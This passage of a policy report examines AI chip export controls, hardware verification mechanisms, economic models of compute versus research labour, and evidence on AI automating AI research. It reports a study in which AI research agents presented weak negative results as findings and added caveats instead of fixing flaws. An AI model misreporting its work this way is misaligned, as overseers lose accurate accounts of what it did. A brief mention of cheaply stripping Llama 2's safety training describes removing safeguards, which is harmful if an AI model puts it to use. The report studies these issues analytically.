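The medium developer can now do everything the large one could do before. The large developer has advanced too, and its budget is still worth ten times as much as the medium one's. A second tenfold gain would give the small developer that earlier capability as well. The Institute for Law & AI article cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes about two and a half years.

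The gap between the developers remains, which matters to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. But it doesn't help a government keep everybody else from designing a new pathogen, because in this example the medium developer gets that capability after two and a half years. The gap may also matter less than it seems to, because once a model can do a task as well as anyone needs, a developer with ten times the compute has no advantage at that task.

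The example assumes that all three developers learn about the better algorithms at the same time. Leading companies now publish less about their methods, and finding better ones takes experiments, which use compute. The large developer might therefore benefit first and keep its lead for longer. Sastry and colleagues still expect capabilities to spread. They suggest that control over compute may affect when and to whom a capability becomes available more than whether it does. They want governments to use the delay to prepare, for instance by using the largest models to build defences against what smaller ones will soon be able to do.

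Exclusion also gives people a reason to evade it. They can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, combine many weaker ones or invest in a separate supply chain. Chinese companies have responded to US controls in such ways. A customer can also hide a training run by splitting it between cloud providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Analysts at RAND, whom Ansari cites, calculate that someone could in theory have disguised its training as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

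Newer training methods make such splitting easier because the machines need to communicate less. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are small compared with frontier systems, and Ansari reports that nobody yet knows whether the approach can work at frontier scale. Splitting a large training run this way would make it harder to find, but it would still need as many chips. The method is therefore less of a problem for a government that controls the sale of new chips than for one that relies on spotting large data centres.

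### Which mechanisms exist

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into those that governments could use now, those that need some engineering, those that need research and those that are speculative. The first group includes export controls, cloud billing records, physical inspection and, at least for finding large sites, monitoring of electricity use. Classifiers based on a cluster's power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only when the customer was not trying to fool them.

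Checking a chip's location looks fairly cheap. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the response. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance. A network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites.

A treaty between rivals would need more than this, because an inspector who knows where the chips are doesn't know what they have been computing. Three mechanisms that could help are still at the research stage:

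- Meters on each chip would count the operations it performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but their purpose is to help engineers find faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's firmware.
- Proof of training would let a developer save snapshots of a model during training so that an inspector could rerun parts of the process and check that they match. Nobody has shown that this works securely and efficiently for a frontier model.
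- Off-switches would disable a chip whose licence had lapsed. In one design, each chip would contain about 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. That comes to at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks so small could also resist attacks that read a chip's secrets from its power use.

The review's main finding is that many of the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception, since it is both ready and well suited to a treaty. Two governments could begin by inspecting each other's declared data centres and monitoring their electricity use, and add meters later. Until the meters are installed, they could check the scale of each other's computing much better than its purpose.

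The hardware also has to resist tampering by its owners. A company might alter a chip's software to avoid a fee, while a state has laboratories that can open chips and alter their circuits. Ansari argues that a treaty needs chips that show inspectors evidence of tampering, but not tamper-proof chips, because altering thousands of them one by one would be impractical even for a state. A fault hidden in the design or at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

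Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread as new chips replace old ones. Work that started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few friendly countries dominate advanced chipmaking, and Ansari expects that dominance to weaken between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, and the readiness ratings come from one researcher's reading of the literature rather than a survey of engineers.

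### From denying to directing

Those who control chips can use existing tools to deny others access and, less completely, to observe how people use the chips. To direct AI, they would have to attach conditions to access. For example, a cloud company acting on a regulator's orders could refuse to host a large new system until its developer submitted the results of an independent audit. The developer would probably comply if it couldn't host the system elsewhere.

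A condition of this kind can be enforced only as far as somebody can check compliance. The cloud company knows how many chip-hours a customer has used and can often tell training from ordinary use, but it can't tell from those records whether a model is learning to design vaccines or poisons. Monitoring the chip wouldn't reveal this either, because the chip handles only a stream of very simple instructions. More ambitious proposals would put a guarded processor between each AI chip and the outside world, to record what data went into a model or to block a large training run until several governments had approved it. Nobody has built one for this purpose. Such a device would let governments block training runs but wouldn't enable them to design better ones.

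The power to veto training runs can come close to the power to direct them. If a government could forbid every large run except one, it would decide which run took place, provided that a capable lab wanted to carry it out. For allocating compute, Sastry and colleagues suggest providing it cheaply to projects that defend against cyberattacks or disease, but they note that the recipients also need people who can use it well. Officials would have to judge in advance which projects deserved it, and owning the chips would not help them do so.

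Control through hardware weakens further once a developer publishes a model. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had spent heavily on making safe. A government could not have prevented this by controlling large data centres, even if it had supervised all of Meta's training.

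## Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

Researchers at a lab that can't get enough advanced chips can look for training methods that need less computation. But their experiments also take chips, and some gains appear only in large experiments, so the shortage slows this search too. How much it slows depends on how well researchers' time can replace compute, and economists have a standard formula for this kind of question.

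### Binding constraints and substitution

An input is a binding constraint if its marginal product is above zero, meaning that one more unit would increase output while all other inputs stayed the same. Suppose each researcher in a lab needs exactly 100 chips and can't use more. If the lab has 50 researchers and 3,000 chips, 20 researchers have no chips for their experiments. Chips are the binding constraint, because another 100 would let one more researcher run experiments, while hiring another researcher would add nothing. With 7,000 chips, researchers would be the binding constraint.

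In real labs, researchers who are short of chips can partly compensate by thinking longer about which experiments to run, or by trying an idea on a smaller model first. More chips and more researchers then both raise output, so each limits it to some degree. Economists measure how much each input matters by its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%.

The usual formula for this situation is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

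F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is the amount of effective research the lab does. K is research compute, the computing used in experiments, and L is research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and ρ expresses σ in a form that simplifies the formula. Doubling both inputs doubles F.

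At σ = 0, the formula describes the rigid lab with 100 chips per researcher. When σ is very large, chips and researchers can replace each other at a fixed rate. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but it approaches K^γ × L^(1−γ) as σ approaches 1. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

### A tenfold cut in chips

The example starts with γ = 0.5 and K = L = 1, so output is 1 for any σ. K then falls to 0.1.

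| σ | Output after the cut | Researchers needed to restore output | Effect of 1% more compute after the cut | Effect of 1% more researchers after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | No number is enough | +0.91% | +0.09% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times as many | +0.50% | +0.50% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 times as many | +0.24% | +0.76% |

When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). After the cut, output is 1/(5 + 0.5), or about 0.18. Hiring researchers shrinks the 0.5 towards zero but leaves the 5 unchanged, so output can never rise above 1/5, or 0.2. When σ = 2, the lab can restore its original output by nearly tripling its staff. Just after the cut, a 1% increase in staff would raise output about three times as much as a 1% increase in chips.

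The low σ in the first row makes researchers as indispensable as chips, so that row doesn't favor the chip view. With γ = 0.5, the formula treats the two inputs identically. If the lab keeps all its chips and loses nine-tenths of its researchers, output also falls to 0.18, and no number of chips can raise it above 0.2.

An advocate of the chip view therefore has to show not only that σ is low, but also that the lab in question is shorter of chips than of researchers and would find it harder to get more chips than to hire more researchers. Both may well be true of labs in a country with good universities and no access to TSMC's best factories. The production function can't establish either condition, because it takes as given what a lab has and can get. A high σ would damage the chip view directly, because researchers could then make up for most of what an export control took away.

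### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from AI companies' spending. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimizing its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose steeply.

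The first specification uses unadjusted research compute and gives σ = 2.58. In the worked example, a lab with that σ could make up for a tenfold cut in chips with 2.5 times as many researchers.

The second specification counts experiments instead. A test on a small network may not predict how a much larger one will behave, so researchers need to run some experiments near the size of the best current models, and these take more compute as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by the compute used for training, and they estimate σ = −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for the rigid lab.

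The two specifications give opposite results because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the decade, compute took a growing share of research spending and wages took a falling share. If price is measured per operation, compute got cheaper, and its growing share is consistent with companies using it to replace researchers. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and spending a growing share on compute despite that is consistent with companies being unable to do without it.

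The data can't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second specification is supposed to measure. The estimate then depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. If headcount didn't respond to prices at all, the estimate of σ would be exactly zero, whether or not labs could replace experiments with careful thought.

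The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of experiments to training of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three, though the two sources may not count the same things as research. An error in the ratio would not affect either estimate of σ if it stayed the same for ten years, but both estimates would be biased if the ratio changed as the companies grew.

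The high estimate of σ also depends heavily on how compute is priced. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price differently, the estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but this change moves σ from above 1 to below it. At 0.89, the lab in the example would need about 24 times as many researchers to recover. The inputs have problems too, since the headcounts don't separate researchers from sales staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

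Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. This experiment would be expensive, but using AI labour instead of people would make it cheaper. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

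Such a survey would need very precise answers. In the worked example, before any cut, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could tell those apart by intuition. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the cases better, because output would rise to 1.8 or 4.3 times its original level, but hardly any manager has seen such a large increase in researchers.

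### When chips do the research

So far, labour has meant people. If AI can do research, chips supply labour as well as experiments. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + AK/c

H is human labour, and K in this term is inference compute, not the research compute of the earlier formula. A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher, so AK/c is the number of AI researchers the lab can run at once.

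Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 9,000 AI ones, then loses nine-tenths of all its chips. It loses nine-tenths of its experiments, as before, but its labour also falls, from 10,000 human and AI researchers combined to 1,900. In the worked example, output falls from 1 to 0.13 when σ is 0.5, and to 0.14 when σ is 1 or 2. The elasticity of substitution makes little difference here because the cut reduces both inputs by nearly the same proportion. Even at σ = 2, the lab would need about 27,000 human researchers to restore its original output.

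This is a much stronger argument for the chip view than a low σ, and it gets stronger as AI's share of labour grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems' total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. If that continued until AI could do everything a researcher does, human researchers would become a small part of L, and a country's research capacity would depend mostly on its chips.

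The equation holds only if AI can do all of a researcher's job. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out what happens when it can do only some of it. The model divides AI research into a large number of tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. In this model σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and it is below 1, since brilliant code doesn't rescue a badly chosen question. With unlimited computing to run AI, the most research the lab can do is

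L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is now human labour alone.

The case of σ = 0.5 shows where this comes from. Research capacity is then 1 divided by the average, over all tasks, of 1/(work done on the task). Unlimited AI labour makes 1/(work done) zero for every automated task. People move to the remaining tasks, which make up 1−α of the total, so each of those gets L/(1−α) of work. The average is therefore (1−α) × (1−α)/L, and capacity is L/(1−α)². The ceiling is 4L if AI can do half the tasks and 100L if it can do nine-tenths of them. With Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, the ceilings are about 6L and 370L.

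At σ = 0 the formula reduces to L/(1−α), which programmers know as Amdahl's law. Speeding up half of a process, however much, can at most double the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a clear example at the company, where human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code.

Tadepalli's model also gives the capacity of a lab with limited chips. The table uses σ = 0.5 and a lab whose chips supply nine times as much labour as its people do. Capacity is in multiples of what the original staff could do without AI.

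| Share of tasks AI can do | Capacity at the start | With a tenth of the chips | With twice the chips | With twice the people | Ceiling with unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 18.2 | 11 | 100 |

In a lab where AI can do half the research tasks, staff are a tighter constraint than chips. Doubling the chips adds 5% to the lab's capacity, while doubling the staff adds 82%. In a lab where AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, doubling the chips adds 82% and doubling the staff adds 10%. Losing nine-tenths of the chips reduces the first lab's capacity by 47% and the second's by 81%. The value of controlling chips therefore depends heavily on how much of research AI can do, and it could rise quickly as that share grows.

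Several of the model's assumptions affect how far these numbers apply. The model includes only inference compute, not the chips that run experiments. If those experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, a real lab would hit a limit well before these ceilings. The model also holds the number of people constant and assumes that AI never takes over every task. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count in the model only as cheaper labour on that task.

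### How much AI research AI does now

The share α is hard to observe because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Anthropic came closest in September 2026 with an index of its own work. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company made the ratings with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check individual ratings.

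If AI could do 26% of tasks without any help, and σ were 0.5, unlimited inference compute would raise research capacity to 1/0.74², or 1.8 times what people could do alone. The true α is probably lower than 26%, since people supervise the work, but the calculation leaves out Claude's help on tasks that people lead. On these figures, people were still a tighter constraint than compute in August, though the index had risen very fast in six months.

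OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, for every day of human work, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code and then running it. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The computing power needed to run AI models has therefore become a substantial research cost.

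eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still decide which problems to work on and which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote.

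OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. One episode suggests that compute already limits its research. On 7 August the company tightened security around Astra, its newest model. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to one kind of Astra training fell by 59%, and teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed processors. Those teams evidently had experiments waiting that a lack of compute had been holding up. The episode doesn't show how much those extra experiments were worth.

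In the best independent test so far, compute was not what limited the AI agent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the research questions from papers by two groups of researchers. The papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a further allowance of chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's version as conference reviewers would.

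The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers warned them of many of the faults that the human graders later found, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it, so a larger budget would probably have made no difference.

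The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. So far, the results fit a distinction in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* between the engineering and the research involved in building a frontier model. Agents can already do much of the engineering, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure, but they are much weaker at research.

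Other estimates of how much AI speeds up research vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in one survey put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and that Anthropic's figure for one of its 2026 models is about 4 times. They find the trend clearer than the size of the effect. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, partly because almost all of it comes from what companies choose to release.

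### Whether progress could speed up without more chips

AI that improves AI research could in principle produce better AI, which would improve research further, all on the same chips. If this loop were strong enough, a lab cut off from new chips could keep accelerating on the ones it had. But discoveries usually get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against this loop.

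In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips depends largely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips for experiments caps effective research, however many AI researchers the lab runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each proportional improvement in algorithms made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers would then already be enough to set off runaway progress. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is possible, but it still depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

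Tadepalli leaves out experiments and derives two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration with a constant number of chips and people. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and it has to become more efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does. Recent trends appear to meet the first condition comfortably but barely meet the second. Each doubling of total research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the condition requires a factor of 2. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ by a factor of ten.

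Cunningham and colleagues reach a somewhat more sceptical result by a different route. They measure AI capability with an index from Epoch AI and multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much a one-point rise in the index adds to research productivity, which nobody knows well. The third is how many points the index rises when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5. The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1, so the second number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but that it has been rising recently.

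In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments that might stop it, but don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. It finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. A lab under an export control would get less from this loop, because it might have the money for more chips but no way to buy them.

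In Tadepalli's model, the number of chips affects how fast a lab progresses but not whether its progress eventually accelerates, because neither of the two conditions for acceleration includes it. Once AI does most of the research, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips would take up to ten times as long for each step. According to The Decoder, only compute limits the pace in Anthropic's scenario for fully automated AI research.

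## How law and alliances make chips controllable

A shortage of chips gives a government power over AI only if that government can cause the shortage. On the chip view it can, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and install. The United States withholds more chips than any other country, but those chips often never enter US territory. Nvidia designs processors in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a buyer in Singapore may install them in Malaysia. US customs officers can't seize a chip that takes this route, so the US government controls it through law and needs companies and governments in those places to cooperate.

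### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An export control is a law that forbids, or requires a license for, the sale or transfer of a good, software or service to particular destinations or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mondaq's *Departments Of Commerce, Treasury, And Justice Warn Foreign-Based Persons Of Increased Enforcement* (2024) explains that the act applies to foreigners as well as Americans. It covers goods that move between two foreign countries or change hands within one.

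The United States can control only goods that fall under its jurisdiction, and the foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction to many goods that have never entered the country. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it was made directly with American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the item may contain no American parts.

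Suppose a company with headquarters in China designs an AI processor and orders it from TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits with Dutch lithography machines, but it also uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers, so the finished chip falls under US jurisdiction. Whether it needs a licence depends first on its "total processing performance", the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Since late 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence, as have some densely packed chips with lower scores.

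If the Chinese design exceeds the limit, TSMC must apply for a licence before delivering the chips. Officials presume they will refuse licences for advanced chips to China, but they consider certain less powerful chips case by case (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

The Bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence even for many ordinary American goods. Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) describes a listing as effectively an export ban in most cases, because officials usually start from the presumption that they will refuse a licence. American officials check buyers' claims by visiting them and looking for the goods, but they need the host government's permission. In October 2022 the Commerce Department therefore adopted a policy of automatically considering companies for listing if their government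 blocks a check, according to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*.

TSMC obeys these rules because it can't replace its American tools and software, and because American customers bring in most of its revenue. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei and made its last deliveries to the company that September.

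But a factory can comply with export controls only if it knows who its customer is. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had made it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million such dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that put more of the checking on factories and packaging companies. A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it has grounds specified in the rule to conclude otherwise.

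### What turns a hub into a chokepoint

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because people gain most by connecting where others already are. A state can exploit a hub by watching what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or by cutting others off from it (the chokepoint effect). To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions, such as statutes and experienced agencies, to issue enforceable orders.

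One of their main cases is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran and warned SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The European Union opposed the sanctions and had direct legal authority over SWIFT, but SWIFT disconnected the banks. Its member banks needed access to dollars, and the US Treasury had an office with long experience punishing banks.

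The SWIFT case counts against the premise that chips are controllable because they are physical, since SWIFT sells a messaging service and a state can withhold that too. Iranian banks were vulnerable because they needed the service every day and had no equally good substitute. A lab with a published algorithm needs nothing more from the person who wrote it, so nobody can cut the lab off. Chips fall in between, since they keep working for years after delivery but a frontier lab soon needs more of them.

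For chips, the United States has the institutions that Farrell and Newman describe, but its jurisdiction is less secure. TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, where local police and courts can enforce their own governments' orders. If Taiwan's government told TSMC to ignore an American rule, Washington could punish the company by cutting off its supply of chipmaking tools, but the United States would then lose the source of nearly all its advanced chips. Washington has not had to make that choice, because Taiwan depends on American military support and has its own export controls. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its restricted list.

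### How Washington gained a hold over Dutch machines

American influence over ASML goes back to research funded by the US government. In the 1980s and 1990s, scientists at US national laboratories did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet lithography. When federal money ran short, Intel organised a consortium of chipmakers that from 1997 put about $250 million into the work at three of the laboratories. The companies gained rights to use the results, but because the technology had come from public laboratories, the Department of Energy had a say in which foreign firms could join.

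It admitted ASML in 1999, after the company promised to do research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy American parts. It did not give the same access to Nikon, then ASML's Japanese rival for the lead in lithography, because American officials still saw Japan as the main threat to their chip industry. ASML later bought two American companies, the lithography firm Silicon Valley Group in 2001 and Cymer of San Diego, which makes the light source for EUV machines, in 2013.

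The 1999 conditions concerned jobs and suppliers. They were not meant to keep the machines from China, and at first the machines' American parts did not give Washington the legal power to block their sale there. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had looked for a way to block the sale directly. The rule it considered applied only if American parts made up more than a quarter of the machine's value, and they did not. American officials lobbied the Dutch prime minister instead, and the Netherlands let the licence lapse.

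The United States has since claimed wider powers. A rule of December 2024 covers foreign chipmaking equipment if it contains any American chip, and officials presume that all such equipment does. Lawyers writing for Mondaq conclude that the rule covers virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. But the Bureau exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan from the new licence requirement for sales to China, because both countries had introduced their own controls in 2023. The United States could withdraw the exemption, which gave these allies a reason to keep their controls.

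American research funding explains only part of this leverage. ASML also relies on German mirrors and lasers, and its engineers spent nearly two decades making the technology work in a factory. But without the American laboratories and suppliers, the US government would have had fewer legal grounds for its claims and less to offer the Dutch government or threaten it with.

### Four years of changing rules

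The first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. They covered both advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The US government has rewritten them repeatedly since then.

| Date | What the United States did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China chips that were above set limits for both speed and chip-to-chip connections | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections |
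| October 2023 | Dropped the connection limit, added a test of performance for the chip's size, and widened licensing to 43 countries | Nvidia designed the slower H20; Chinese companies rented chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and listed 140 more organisations | China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
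| January 2025 | Announced a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule | The new administration said in May that it would not enforce the system |
| April 2025 | Required a licence to sell China the H20 | The administration agreed in July to grant licences |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the faster H200 to China case by case | Chinese buyers also needed Beijing's consent |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies and shipments to five more countries | Existing suppliers had 90 days to get a licence |

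Until 2025, most changes to the rules closed gaps that buyers and sellers had found. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the October 2023 rules created a grey zone in which sellers had to notify the government about chips that were below the limit but could still defeat the rules' purpose.

The AI Diffusion Rule was much more ambitious. The Biden administration tried to use the demand for chips to decide where the world's AI infrastructure would be built. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners whose companies could have imported chips with few restrictions. Most other countries would have had a national quota. A company that wanted general permission to build data centres around the world would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States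 and certain allied countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

The Trump administration then reversed itself twice on what China could buy. After the government required a licence to sell China the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials told the company they would grant licences, and in August the president announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December he said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the official measure of performance.

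The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists further conditions, including safeguards against remote use by others and proof that American customers have enough supply. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. The Constitution forbids a tax on exports, but testing brings the chips into the country, where the government can collect a 25% import tariff on them.

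TSMC's dominance in fabrication and the physical properties of the chips barely changed during these reversals. The US government changed its mind about revenue, Nvidia's market share and relations with Beijing. China's government also had influence, because it can discourage or refuse imports of chips that Washington is willing to sell. Nvidia had lost its access to the Chinese market by November 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

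### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still rent time on one in another country. For years the Bureau seemed to allow this. It had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of American chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

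The Bureau released a rule on remote access, aimed at this business, on 16 November 2026. Holland & Knight give the effective date as 19 November. A foreign data centre or its chip supplier needs a licence when remote access for customers based in China, or any other country under a US arms embargo, exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 72 processors each, exceed this limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice the limit each year without a licence.

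Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads. They also can't rent to an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company. If an operator won't disclose enough about its customers, the chip supplier must presume a violation unless it can resolve the doubt. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users.

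It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A third group of provisions makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at foreign factories. These provisions also affect designers in other countries. Holland & Knight warn that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for the automatic authorisation open to designers in many allied countries, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption.

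According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau will also look for foreign governments that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing for the whole country. Malaysia and Singapore can send far more inspectors to their own data centres than the United States can, so the control will depend heavily on whether such threats persuade them to help.

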